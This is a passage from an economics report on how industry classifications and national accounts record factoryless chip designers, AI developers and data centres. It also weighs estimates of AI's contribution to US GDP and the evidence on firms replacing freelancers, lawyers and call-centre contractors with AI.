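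Kamal, an economist at the Census Bureau, tested whether combining the two surveys would help. About 4,900 companies had answered both, and about 40% gave conflicting answers. In nearly all of these cases, the head office said the company bought no contract manufacturing, while at least one of its sites said it did. Differences in the surveys' wording may explain some of this. Counting firms without factory workers that answered yes in either survey gave 16,500 factoryless producers. Requiring a yes in both gave 400, partly because few companies received both surveys.

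Similarly, Bayard and colleagues found that in 2002 only 48% of the matched chip designers, whose business model was already known, reported both designing products and buying contract manufacturing.

Kamal then compared the 16,500 firms with companies that neither owned factories nor bought contract manufacturing. The factoryless firms spent an average of $3.0 million on research, compared with $0.9 million for the others, and 59% of them imported goods, compared with 19%. They also held more patents and trademarks. Kamal suggests using such records to build a statistical model that identifies factoryless producers without relying on survey answers alone. This approach seems the most promising, but the comparison group included retailers and transport companies, and almost any company that sells its own products would spend more on research than they do. Separating chip designers from ordinary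 electronics wholesalers would be a harder test.

### From owning the materials to owning the design

Under ISIC Revision 4, the international classification, a firm that contracted out all of its production was a manufacturer only if it owned the materials that went into the product. Otherwise it belonged in trade. The American committee rejected this rule as impractical because contracts change with market conditions. When credit is tight or factories are busy, a contractor may insist that its customer pay for materials in advance, and that should not change the customer's industry. By 2017 a UN expert group had found "little support" for a test based on materials, according to the UN Statistics Division.

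Under ISIC Revision 5, a firm that contracts out all of its production belongs in manufacturing if it owns, or has the right to use, the intellectual property in the product, such as the design. Otherwise it belongs in trade, since it is only buying finished goods to resell. Eurostat's *Outsourcing and Factoryless Goods Producers (FGP)* (2025) gives the European version, in which the firm must own the finished goods and either the materials or the intellectual property to count as a manufacturer. The new NACE puts such a firm in the same class as if it made the goods itself.

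Suppose $50 million of the $400 million that the foundry charges the invented chip designer is for silicon wafers. The designer could instead buy the wafers itself and pay the foundry $350 million. In a third case, it could stop designing and resell chips that another company designed, with the same sales and costs.

| Arrangement | ISIC Revision 4 | ISIC Revision 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry buys the wafers | Trade, output $600 million | Manufacturing, output $1,000 million |
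| Designer buys the wafers | Manufacturing, output $1,000 million | Manufacturing, output $1,000 million |
| Firm resells another company's chips | Trade, output $600 million | Trade, output $600 million |

Under the old rule, changing who paid for $50 million of wafers moved 1,000 jobs between sectors and changed measured output by $400 million. The new rule classifies the firm by whether it has rights to the design, so who pays for the wafers no longer affects its sector or measured output. This criterion is much closer to what the firm's staff do.

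The new rule still depends on information statisticians often lack. The British options paper lists identifying these firms and establishing who owns their materials as practical problems. Eurostat's rule also puts the designer in the same class as companies that run their own chip plants. A country that adopts it could report a growing chip industry while its last chip plant closes, unless it publishes separate figures for factoryless producers. Eurostat says it is too early for a separate category and encourages countries to develop ways of identifying these firms.

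### What is public about Nvidia's code

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics keep individual employers' industry codes confidential, so outsiders cannot look up how either agency classifies Nvidia's American sites. Bayard and colleagues used Census Bureau records on chip designers but could publish only group totals. The company names they give, such as Qualcomm and AMD, come from public sources.

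IBISWorld, a market research company, lists Nvidia's main industry as semiconductor and related device manufacturing, and also puts it in IT consulting. These labels describe what the company sells, and statistical agencies do not have to follow them.

Under the Census Bureau's general practice, an Nvidia site that mainly arranges production and sells chips would probably be in wholesale trade, a laboratory in professional and technical services, and a head office in the management of companies. Nvidia could then employ thousands of Americans without adding any jobs to manufacturing. Bernard and Fort similarly concluded in 2013 that none of Apple's American sites would be in the manufacturing sector. Under ISIC Revision 5, a statistician classifying Nvidia as a single enterprise would put all of its American jobs in manufacturing if chips were its main activity.

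Nvidia is now so large that if an agency gave one of its larger sites a new industry code, the change could show up in the national figures for a narrow industry. Epoch AI estimates the company's pre-tax income in the United States at about $120 billion between January 2025 and January 2026. That is of the same order as the $96 billion that Bayard and colleagues' strict test would have moved into manufacturing in 2007 for all factoryless wholesalers together.

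## Where do AI developers and data centres appear in the national accounts?

Companies such as Nvidia design the chips used in data centres, which supply computing power to AI developers, who then sell access to their models. Each stage has its own industry code, which also covers businesses that have nothing to do with AI. To measure what AI adds to a country's output, economists have to separate it from other activity in several industries, and their estimates differ widely.

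### The codes along the supply chain

The table gives the American codes for the main stages. It leaves out chip designers, which agencies spread across several sectors.

| Activity | NAICS code | Sector |
|---|---|---|
| Making chips | 3344 Semiconductors and other electronic components | Manufacturing |
| Building data centres | 23 Construction | Construction |
| Renting out computing power | 518 Computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting | Information |
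| Publishing AI software | 5132 Software publishers | Information |
| Writing AI software for a client | 5415 Computer systems design | Professional, scientific and technical services |
| AI research | 5417 Scientific research and development | Professional, scientific and technical services |

Suppose a household pays $30 for a chatbot subscription. The developer pays $20 of that to a data centre company, which spends $1 on electricity. If the three companies buy no other inputs, software publishing adds $10 of value, computing infrastructure adds $19 and utilities add $1. Counting only software publishing would therefore capture a third of the value added.

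The split between industries also depends on which unit is classified. A developer's separate research laboratory counts as scientific research in American tables, which classify each establishment, but as software publishing in European tables that classify whole firms.

*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that AI model developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's gross output. Their value added may be much smaller than their gross output, as in the chatbot example, where it is a third.

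The buyer determines where the sale appears in GDP. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, give hypothetical examples:

| Purchase | Entry in GDP |
|---|---|
| A consumer subscribes to ChatGPT | Consumer spending |
| OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud | Investment in research and development |
| The Department of Defense runs its models on Microsoft's cloud | Government spending |
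| A foreign firm uses a Google data centre in the United States | Exports of computer services |
| A company subscribes to ChatGPT for its staff | None of its own, because it is an intermediate input |

Three economists at the Bank of Italy found no data on how AI sales divide between final buyers and firms. They assume that a large share goes to final buyers because most ordinary firms have only begun to use AI.

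### Why AI has no line of its own

Industry codes mostly ignore the technology a business uses. Statistics Canada's *Notice of release of the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) Canada* states that the guiding principle of the latest version, from 2022, is to group online activities with their offline equivalents. The revision therefore removed the separate category for online shops. By the same principle, a translation service that uses a language model belongs in the same industry as one that employs translators.

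Agencies have added AI to the lists of examples that help businesses choose a code. The 2022 version of NAICS lists AI research as an example under research in the physical, engineering and life sciences (541715), and robot programming under custom programming (541511). Statistics Canada calls such edits "virtual" changes because they do not change the category's scope. An AI laboratory can now find its code more easily, but its figures are still combined with those of chemistry laboratories.

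Product categories are more detailed than industries, but they don't isolate AI either. One semiconductor category in the 2022 North American product list covers chips, wafers and heat sinks together, according to Highfill and colleagues at BEA.

Company accounts provide little of the missing detail on AI. Carpinelli and colleagues note that the largest cloud companies do not separate AI revenue from ordinary services such as web hosting. Google and Meta do not publish the revenue of their AI research units. A new industry code for AI developers might therefore capture a company like OpenAI fairly well but miss much of the AI work at larger technology companies.

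### Is AI an asset?

The national accounts already treat research and software as investment, which includes much of what developers spend on models. Statisticians disagree about whether to treat AI as a separate asset. The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international rules for calculating GDP, introduces AI as a distinct asset, according to Coyle and Poquiz.

Highfill and colleagues took a different view in a January 2025 working paper. They wrote that they "do not view AI itself as an asset type", although developing and applying AI leads companies to invest. They count as assets the research behind the algorithms, the software that contains them and the machinery that makes the chips. The paper does not necessarily represent BEA's position, and their April 2026 summary neither repeats nor withdraws the statement.

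Giving AI its own line would affect the detail of the accounts more than the total. If a developer spends $100 million creating a model, the accounts might record $60 million as research and $40 million as software. Moving both amounts to a new AI line would leave investment and GDP unchanged, but readers could see how much went into AI. GDP would rise only if the new line also captured investment that the accounts now miss, such as the time an insurer's claims staff spend building their own AI tools.

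In practice, it is hard to decide what to count on a separate line for AI. A model that a developer trains from scratch is easy to identify, but a customer-service program may contain a little AI and a lot of ordinary code. Coyle and Poquiz also warn that AI investment is hard to value. Statisticians value software that firms build for themselves at what it cost to make. If they do the same for AI models, a failed model that cost $100 million counts for as much as a successful one that cost the same. A separate line would probably work well for AI developers but poorly for the many firms that add AI to existing software.

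### What a satellite account would need

A satellite account regroups national accounts data around a theme that industry codes don't isolate. BEA has produced them for tourism, outdoor recreation, the marine economy and the digital economy. The digital economy made up 10.0% of American GDP in 2022. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps for making a satellite account, and each step lacks something needed for AI.

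| Step | What is missing for AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the product categories that contain it | An agreed definition of AI production |
| 2. Estimate its share of each category | Figures that separate AI from other chips, software and research |
| 3. Calculate value added, jobs and pay by industry | Costs and staffing for AI production alone |

Definitions of AI vary widely. The Census Bureau's definition includes data analytics and decision-making systems, so it would cover a lot of software that companies used long before chatbots. Highfill and colleagues suggest starting with chips, software publishing, computer and data services, and research. They add that data centre construction could arguably be included too. Including it would matter because buildings and power supply make up about a third of the cost of a new AI site.

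For the second step, American trade data have dozens of semiconductor categories, but they mix AI chips with others. BEA could buy figures from a market research firm, if it had the money, or use chip companies' annual reports, which may not separate American production from foreign. For software, it could use the number of data scientists and similar staff at software companies, but the economists think this could only give an upper bound, since these people also do other work. The best data on AI research spending come from a 2019 government survey in which 2,590 companies reported such spending, but later surveys have not asked the question consistently.

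The third step can misstate AI value added because the tables link products to industries but hold only one set of costs for each industry. Suppose software publishers have sales of $100 billion and value added of $60 billion, and BEA has established that $20 billion of the sales are AI. Applying the industry's average ratio of value added to sales gives AI value added of $12 billion. But if AI developers pay two-thirds of their revenue to data centres, as in the chatbot example, their value added is less than $7 billion.

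Highfill and colleagues expect new survey questions to take many years to produce usable data. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge agencies to start on AI satellite accounts now. Brookings' *Counting AI* sets out a plan for adding data on AI investment and use to the US national accounts.

### Data centres and imported equipment

Data centres are the most visible part of the AI economy in official figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) tracks private spending on their construction monthly, but its equipment series covers all computers, not just those in data centres.

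*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI site at $8.2 billion. About two-thirds is computing equipment and the rest is buildings and power supply. All of this counts as investment in GDP, but statisticians subtract imports because GDP measures domestic production. If 90% of the equipment and 10% of the rest come from abroad, imports are about $5.2 billion and the site adds about $3.0 billion to US GDP.

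During construction, much of that $3.0 billion is counted in the construction industry. Once the site opens, its output is counted in computing infrastructure. Technology companies increasingly lease data centres from developers and investment funds, and a landlord that leases out only the building is counted in real estate.

Ignoring imports makes AI look far more important to growth. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*, reported the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that information processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American GDP but 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Without them, he calculated, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1%.

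Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted imports of technology goods from the same kind of investment. Growth rates in the table are annualised.

| | 2025 Q1 | 2025 Q2 | 2025 Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of investment in computers | 104% | 62% | 46% |
| Growth of computer imports | 236% | 47% | 24% |
| GDP growth | −0.6% | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| Technology investment's contribution, net of imports (points) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

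Before imports are subtracted, the contribution in the first quarter was more than one percentage point. The economists put the average net contribution at around 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, though their quarterly figures work out closer to 15%. The net first-quarter figure may be too low. Servers that companies have imported but not yet installed count as stocks rather than as this kind of investment, so subtracting all imports removes too much.

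The answer changes again when different imports are counted. In Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, imports of computers and semiconductors roughly offset investment in information equipment and software, except in the second quarter.

Carpinelli and colleagues also measured the contribution from the production side, by adding up value added in computer and electronics manufacturing, data processing and internet services, and computer systems design. These industries contributed 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. The figures include the output of existing data centres and software companies as well as new investment, but they also include much that is not AI. More than half of the second-quarter contribution came from computer systems design, which also includes ordinary IT contractors.

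The investment boom continued in 2026. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter, with investment in computers up 37.4% and software up 9.6%. Imports of AI-related goods also rose sharply.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the effect of this boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment exceeded its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, leaving about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. The estimated increase in GDP was also about 0.3% after allowing for effects on the rest of the economy and the response of interest rates. Including the rise in AI-related share prices, which makes households richer and more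 willing to spend, raised the estimate to 0.6%.

The result depends heavily on the trend subtracted and the import share assumed. Without subtracting the trend, the same spending was about 2.5% of GDP, and the domestic quarter of that is 0.6%. Furman thinks the true import share could be above the assumed 75%. If it were 90%, the direct effect of the above-trend spending would be only 0.13% of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh's typical site has a lower import share, about 63% at the rates in the example above. For the share to reach 75%, equipment would have to be about four-fifths of the cost.

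The boom also hides a decline elsewhere in construction. Adjusted for costs, Furman finds that spending on non-residential building other than data centres and power fell by 13% over the past year, and factory building fell by 22%. In the construction sector's total, some of the growth in data centres cancels out these declines.

### AI as an economy of its own

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, propose a measure called "AI GDP". They imagine all American data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland and sells it AI services. AI GDP is what the island produces minus what it buys. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, set up by the AI developer Anthropic, but did this research in other roles.

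Their estimate does not depend on industry codes. It has five steps:

1. Estimate how much electricity AI data centres use, and convert it into hours of chip use.
2. Multiply the hours by the lowest contract price for renting each kind of chip. This values American AI computing at $219 billion in 2025, up from $37 billion in 2023.
3. Assume that half of the computing goes into research and training, and count that half as investment.
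4. Assume that the other half serves customers, and that companies sell the resulting services for 1.5 times the cost of the computing.
5. Subtract electricity and labour.

| Component, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Research and training | 110 |
| Sales of AI services | 164 |
| Electricity | −12 |
| Labour | −11 |
| AI GDP | 251 |

Estimated AI GDP is about 0.8% of American GDP. The split of computing between training and serving customers is the least well documented assumption, but it makes little difference. AI GDP would be about $268 billion if 70% of the computing served customers and about $233 billion if 30% did. Errors in the rental price matter more, because nearly every component depends on it. Because the estimate starts from computing, it also includes free chatbots, which bring in no revenue from users.

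Like ordinary GDP, the measure does not subtract the cost of equipment wearing out. That cost could be large, because AI chips may lose value quickly as better ones appear. Much of the $251 billion pays for chips, most of which were made abroad.

Korinek and McKelvey's figures for growth after inflation are much higher. They track the lowest price of a model at each level of performance and find that it falls by about 97% a year. Models also give longer answers each year, so the effective price falls by 94%, and a dollar buys about 16 times as much AI output as the year before. On this basis, AI GDP grew by about 2,600% in 2024 and again in 2025. In 2023 prices, it reached $31 trillion, more than the American economy produced in 2023.

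The $31 trillion figure values the AI output of 2025 at 2023 prices. Customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of that output at those prices, so no one could have earned that amount. The figure also depends on the assumption that a model's usefulness rises in proportion to its scores on standard tests, which Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge is uncertain. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) raises the related objection that quality adjustments have limits in GDP because GDP measures market transactions.

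Even so, the choice of price index matters. Carollo and colleagues found that software prices have risen recently, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. If a program's price rises from $100 to $110 because it now includes an AI assistant, and statisticians treat the increase as inflation, the assistant adds nothing to real output. Official figures could therefore show software prices rising while the price of AI falls sharply.

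Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed into final products. They present these figures as an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasuring AI already distorts the headline figures much.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
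| Furman, 2025 | Investment in information equipment and software, including imports | 92% of growth in the first half of 2025 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by spending | Similar investment, minus technology imports | 0.2 to 0.6 points of annual growth, 2025 Q1–Q3 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues, by industry | Value added in three technology industries | 0.5 and 0.7 points of annual growth, 2025 Q1–Q2 |
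| Furman, 2026 | Above-trend data centre spending, minus imports | GDP 0.3% higher in 2026 Q3 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | AI computing and services | About 0.8% of GDP in 2025 |

Some of the figures are growth rates and others are shares of GDP. A one-point contribution to annualised growth in a single quarter raises GDP by about 0.25%. The contributions in the second row therefore add up to just under 0.3% of GDP over nine months, close to Furman's figure for 2026. The match is partly a coincidence, because Furman's figure covers a longer period but leaves out both software and any spending in line with the earlier trend.

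In the last two rows, Furman's estimate covers building and equipping data centres, while Korinek and McKelvey's covers what the data centres produce once they are running. Although these are different activities, adding the two figures would not give AI's effect on GDP, because AI's share of GDP can rise without GDP rising, as it did when the invented insurer replaced its clerks with an AI service.

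Carpinelli and colleagues expect sales of AI services from new data centres to add to GDP on a scale similar to the investment in them. They calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at cloud companies' advertised prices. The rental figures assume full use, and large customers often negotiate lower prices. Using lower contract prices, Korinek and McKelvey value American AI computing in 2025 at $219 billion, while Van Nieuwerburgh puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion. Some of that spending was abroad or unrelated to AI, but the comparison suggests that production had not yet caught up with investment.

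### The 2027 revision

The next version of NAICS, due in January 2027, is unlikely to make AI much easier to find. Statistics Canada considered reviewing code 518 because data centres were changing quickly, particularly through their role in AI. It instead put the review on the agenda for the following revision, due in 2032 under the five-year cycle, explaining that the three NAICS countries had not discussed the subject at their joint meetings and that research on the Canadian industry was only beginning.

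Canada also made no structural changes to the information sector or to professional, scientific and technical services, the two sectors that contain most AI development. It did not adopt a proposal to divide the professional sector at the three-digit level, where a single category combines AI research with law and accountancy. It did add industry categories for electric vehicle batteries and short-term rentals.

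It is unclear whether the Office of Management and Budget has announced its decisions on the American version. Statistics Canada's *What We Heard Report* explains that all three countries must approve changes to the first five digits of a code. Unless the countries hold joint discussions, code 518 will probably keep its shared structure until 2032.

The United States could still give AI data centres their own code by splitting the category at the sixth digit, which each country controls. The figures would take time to appear because the Census Bureau has not finished moving its surveys to the 2022 codes.

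## Is AI changing what firms buy in and what they do themselves?

Outsourcing, which moves work from one employer to another, explains about a sixth of the fall in manufacturing's share of American jobs. AI could increase outsourcing or reverse it, and either would distort the industry tables again. The clearest evidence from 2025 and 2026 is that many companies have stopped buying freelance work and that worldwide employment in call centres is falling. There is little evidence that companies are taking work back from suppliers, partly because few data sources could show it.

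### Why AI could push either way

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs. Finding a supplier, agreeing terms and checking the work all take time, so a company often does better to employ people directly. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could do these tasks at very low cost, which would favour buying in. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds another factor, how quickly knowledge goes out of date. If a company has to relearn its AI tools every few months, it bears the whole cost itself, whereas a supplier could spread that cost across fifty clients.

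The opposite argument is that AI lets a company's own staff do work that used to need a specialist. The economist Luis Garicano takes this view, according to Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, who put both arguments into one model. A company that needs q units of some service a year can buy them at a price p each. Or it can pay a fixed cost F to maintain its own capability, plus a cost c per unit. If p is higher than c, doing the work in-house is cheaper once

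q ≥ F ÷ (p − c)

AI can lower all three costs. The table applies the formula to an invented company that needs lawyers to review contracts.

| | Fixed cost per year | In-house cost per contract | Outside price per contract | Contracts a year that justify in-house work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | $200 | $500 | 1,000 |
| AI lowers only the company's costs | $240,000 | $100 | $500 | 600 |
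| AI also lowers the outside price | $240,000 | $100 | $300 | 1,200 |

A company with 800 contracts a year would buy the service in the first case, bring it in-house in the second and buy it again in the third. Whether AI leads firms to buy in more or do more themselves therefore depends on whose costs it cuts faster, the suppliers' or their clients', and that can only be determined from data.

AI may also change what firms sell. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that firms using AI agents might expand into new industries, partly because they can copy an improvement in one agent to all the others. Statistics that classify whole enterprises would record such a firm's new work under its old industry until the new business became its largest.

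### From freelancers to AI subscriptions

The most direct evidence of a switch from freelancers to AI comes from company payments. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, which handles card payments and invoices for businesses and where Stevens works. It covers companies that bought from freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that used the platforms in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

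Some of that drop would have happened without AI, because a company that needed a designer in spring 2022 might not need one in spring 2025. Companies chosen because they were buying at one time are likely to buy less later. Stevens tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing heavy users of the platforms with light ones. Among the heaviest users, each $1 fall in freelance spending came with a 3-cent rise in AI spending. In the next group, the rise was 30 cents. But heavy users' spending on the platforms also had further to fall, and Stevens notes that it was already significantly higher in late 2021.

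The same figures show that little of the AI spending can have replaced freelancers. The platforms' share fell by 0.52 percentage points. If firms replaced each dollar of that spending with 30 cents of AI spending, this accounts for about 0.16 of the 2.85 points that went to AI companies, or 6%. Stevens cannot tell what the rest replaced, if anything, because the data leave out the companies' payrolls. The data also leave out the cost of engineers hired to run AI systems, so the savings may be smaller than they look.

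Job advertisements on the platforms also fell. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding, which AI can often do, had fallen by 21% relative to posts for more manual work. Their result is reported in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of freelancers in Bangladesh. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises work by Teutloff and colleagues, who found the sharpest declines in short jobs. In fields that complement AI, such as machine learning, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for beginners.

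Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people do with ChatGPT and what clients request on Upwork. They sorted more than 36,000 conversations into Upwork's own categories of work. In 43 of 63 categories, the results fit the idea that ChatGPT substitutes for freelancers, because the activity was either relatively common in ChatGPT and lost share on Upwork, or relatively rare in ChatGPT and gained share. The clearest example is content writing, where posts fell at more than twice the overall rate between early 2023 and early 2025. The other 20 categories did not fit simple substitution, including 14 that lost share although ChatGPT users seldom did that kind of work.

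Clients have also started to buy new things. Fixed-price projects that involve AI had budgets about 52% higher than other projects in the same category and month. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both gain if AI and freelancers complement each other, and they did not match individual clients to their ChatGPT use. Still, the larger budgets suggest that some clients hire outsiders to do what AI has made possible, which fits the argument for buying in.

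Industry job counts would show almost none of this shift from freelancers to AI software. Most freelancers are self-employed, and payroll statistics leave out the self-employed, so a client can stop using them without lowering the job count in any industry. If the freelancer lives abroad, the client's country records lower imports of services and higher spending on software.

### Have companies hired their own lawyers?

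Lawyers are a good test case for insourcing because clients and law firms both employ them, and household surveys record each worker's occupation and industry. Zhang and colleagues used the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, to count employed lawyers in 42 states. They classified private-sector lawyers working outside the legal services industry as in-house.

| Year | In-house share of private-sector employed lawyers |
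|---|---|
| 2010 | 22.8% |
| 2019 | 28.7% |
| 2024 | 29.0% |

Almost all of the increase in in-house lawyers came before generative AI. Part of it may reflect a 2013 change to the survey's industry codes rather than real growth, because the change coincided with a jump in the series. Industries that adopted AI faster did not add in-house lawyers faster. Each extra percentage point of businesses using AI was associated with a 0.4% fall in the number of in-house lawyers, well within the margin of error.

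In law, at least, employment had not shifted in-house by 2024, contrary to a common impression. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *AI & the Legal Profession* describes "record profits and aggressive insourcing at once". In *AI Is Coming for the Economic Consulting Industry*, Birjandi and Zadeh (2026) expect AI to cut demand for outside economists and move some of them to clients' own teams.

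The estimate for 2024 is so imprecise that the test could have missed a rise of two percentage points in the in-house share, or more than 10,000 lawyers. The test also covers a year when a company could hardly have replaced its law firm with AI models, and models have improved since. On a benchmark of legal tasks from the AI company Harvey, the best model completed about 7% of tasks in full in May 2026 and 25% in October. The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence about 2027.

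Zhang and colleagues also found changes that do not move work from one industry to another. Billable hours at the largest American law firms grew by 0.1% in 2025, while hours at midsize firms grew by about 5% in the second half of the year. Clients appear to be sending more routine work to cheaper firms, which have the same industry code. Some individuals have stopped using lawyers. The share of federal civil cases in which someone represented themselves, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from 11.6% in the 2022 fiscal year to 16.8% in 2025. Work that people do for themselves does not count as output in any industry. Households' total spending on legal services did not fall, however.

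### Call centres: fewer worldwide, more in the Philippines

Call centres are the largest case, because companies moved large numbers of these jobs to contractors before AI could do any of the work. Revelio Labs sells workforce data, and its October 2026 report *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

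The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre headcount moved with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT's release, then stalled or fell while other white-collar work kept growing. This comparison is better evidence of an AI effect than the worldwide total, because a general slowdown would have hit both kinds of work. It doesn't rule out causes specific to call centres, such as customers moving to apps and websites.

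The Philippines' contact-centre association counted 1.68 million full-time workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million in 2024, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). The association forecast 1.73 million for 2026.

Both figures can be right, partly because employment can grow in one country while the global total shrinks. If the world had 10 million call-centre workers at the peak, a 5.3% fall would be a loss of 530,000 jobs. If the Philippines gained 60,000, the rest of the world would have lost 590,000.

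AI can move jobs to the Philippines while reducing the total number. Suppose a contractor has 500 agents in Ohio and moves their calls to Manila, where an AI assistant helps the new staff. In one workplace study, cited by The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026), such a tool raised the number of problems that support staff resolved per hour by 15%. At that rate, 435 people can handle the calls. The United States loses 500 jobs and the Philippines gains 435, a net loss of 65. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune that AI may make it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers.

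The two sources also count different things. Revelio Labs compares call-centre work with other kinds of office role, a grouping closer to occupation than to industry. The Philippine figure covers an industry segment that includes both calls and back-office processing. That segment makes up about 89% of the country's outsourcing workforce, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (2026). If a company moved staff from answering phones to checking medical claims, the first count would fall and the second would not change.

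Finally, the Philippine total may include people with no work. Under Philippine law, an employer can put staff on "floating status" for up to six months without ending their employment, as Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* explains. Unions say thousands of outsourcing workers are on floating status. If employers include them in their returns, the total will fall months after the work does.

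Job growth in the Philippines' wider outsourcing industry is slowing. Nearshore Americas reports that employment grew by 8.2% in 2023 and that the industry expects 3.6% growth in 2026, with revenue growing faster than jobs in both years. The industry has cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million, compared with 1.90 million jobs in 2025. The Straits Times describes the cut as partly a correction of an over-ambitious goal, since reaching 2.5 million would have taken growth of about 9.6% a year. American proposals to bring call centres home could also be deterring clients.

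Contract data are consistent with the Revelio Labs data. Jones (2026), in *Index Insider*, reports that the annual value of business process outsourcing contracts fell by 14% in 2025, with declines in all three world regions. A lower value can mean less work or a lower price for the same work, so it does not show how much work clients brought back in-house.

### Where the lost job is recorded

When a client replaces a contractor's staff with AI, the statistics record the job losses in the contractor's industry and country. About 75% of the Philippine call center industry's clients are in the United States, according to the Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025), so US companies make many of the decisions that affect Philippine jobs.

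Suppose an American telephone company pays a Philippine contractor $10 million a year for the work of 500 agents. It ends the contract and buys an AI service from an American developer for $3 million. Its sales stay the same, and neither the developer nor the contractor buys any inputs.

| | United States | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in telecommunications | No change | No change |
| Jobs in call centres | No change | −500 |
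| Value added in telecommunications | +$7 million | No change |
| Value added in software | +$3 million | No change |
| Value added in call centres | No change | −$10 million |
| GDP | +$10 million | −$10 million |

American telecommunications produces more value added with the same staff, so its productivity appears to rise. The job losses do not appear in American tables, and Philippine tables do not record that a telephone company was responsible for them. If the Philippine contractor wins enough new business in the same year to add 600 jobs, its industry shows a net gain of 100 jobs, and the loss disappears from the industry total as well.

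If the agents had worked in the United States, the 500 jobs would have disappeared from either business support or telecommunications in the American tables, depending on who employed the agents, as with the insurer's clerks.

When a client ends a contract, the contractor's staff can lose their jobs. Nearshore Americas describes a complaint by former employees of TTEC, an American company with call centres in the Philippines, who say they lost their jobs because Verizon had ended its contract. Nearshore Americas gives no reason for Verizon's decision. AI may have had no part in it, and Philippine job figures would not show whether it did.

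### What data would show insourcing?

No official series measures how much work companies take back from suppliers, and the studies above don't together provide an estimate. Employment data are especially poor at showing insourcing by AI, because the client may not hire anyone. Zhang and colleagues point out that if AI lets a legal department handle more contracts with the same staff, work comes in-house without raising in-house headcount. The job figures would then show only a smaller law firm, which could have shrunk for other reasons.

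Payment records could come closest to answering this question. Ramp can already see what its customers pay by card and invoice, so a study like Stevens's could follow payments to call-centre contractors, translation agencies and law firms instead of freelance platforms. Adding payroll data would distinguish companies that replaced a contractor with AI from those that hired the contractor's staff. Ramp's customers are not typical of all businesses, so a statistical agency would need to collect the same information from a representative sample.

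A survey could also ask firms directly. In a World Bank survey reported by Manila Bulletin, two-thirds of Philippine firms exporting digital services said they were implementing AI, and a quarter had seen a shift in the structure of their jobs. But these firms are sellers, and may not know why a client left. It would be more useful to ask buyers whether they ended or reduced a contract in the past year, what the contract was for, and whether their own staff, another supplier or software now does the work. If buyers also gave the contract's value and the supplier's country, their answers would show how much work had moved and which industry had lost it.

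## Do industries that use more AI show different jobs and output?

If AI lets companies produce more with fewer people, output per worker should grow faster in industries that use a lot of it than in industries that use little. Researchers can check this with industry figures and a survey of which firms use AI, without the contract and payment data that agencies lack. Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared US industries in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* and found that productivity growth improved after 2021 by about 2 percentage points a year more in the heaviest AI users than in other industries. But a large part of that gap came from a slowdown in the other industries, and the gap is no longer statistically significant when the list of heavy users changes by one sector.

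### Eleven industries against fifty

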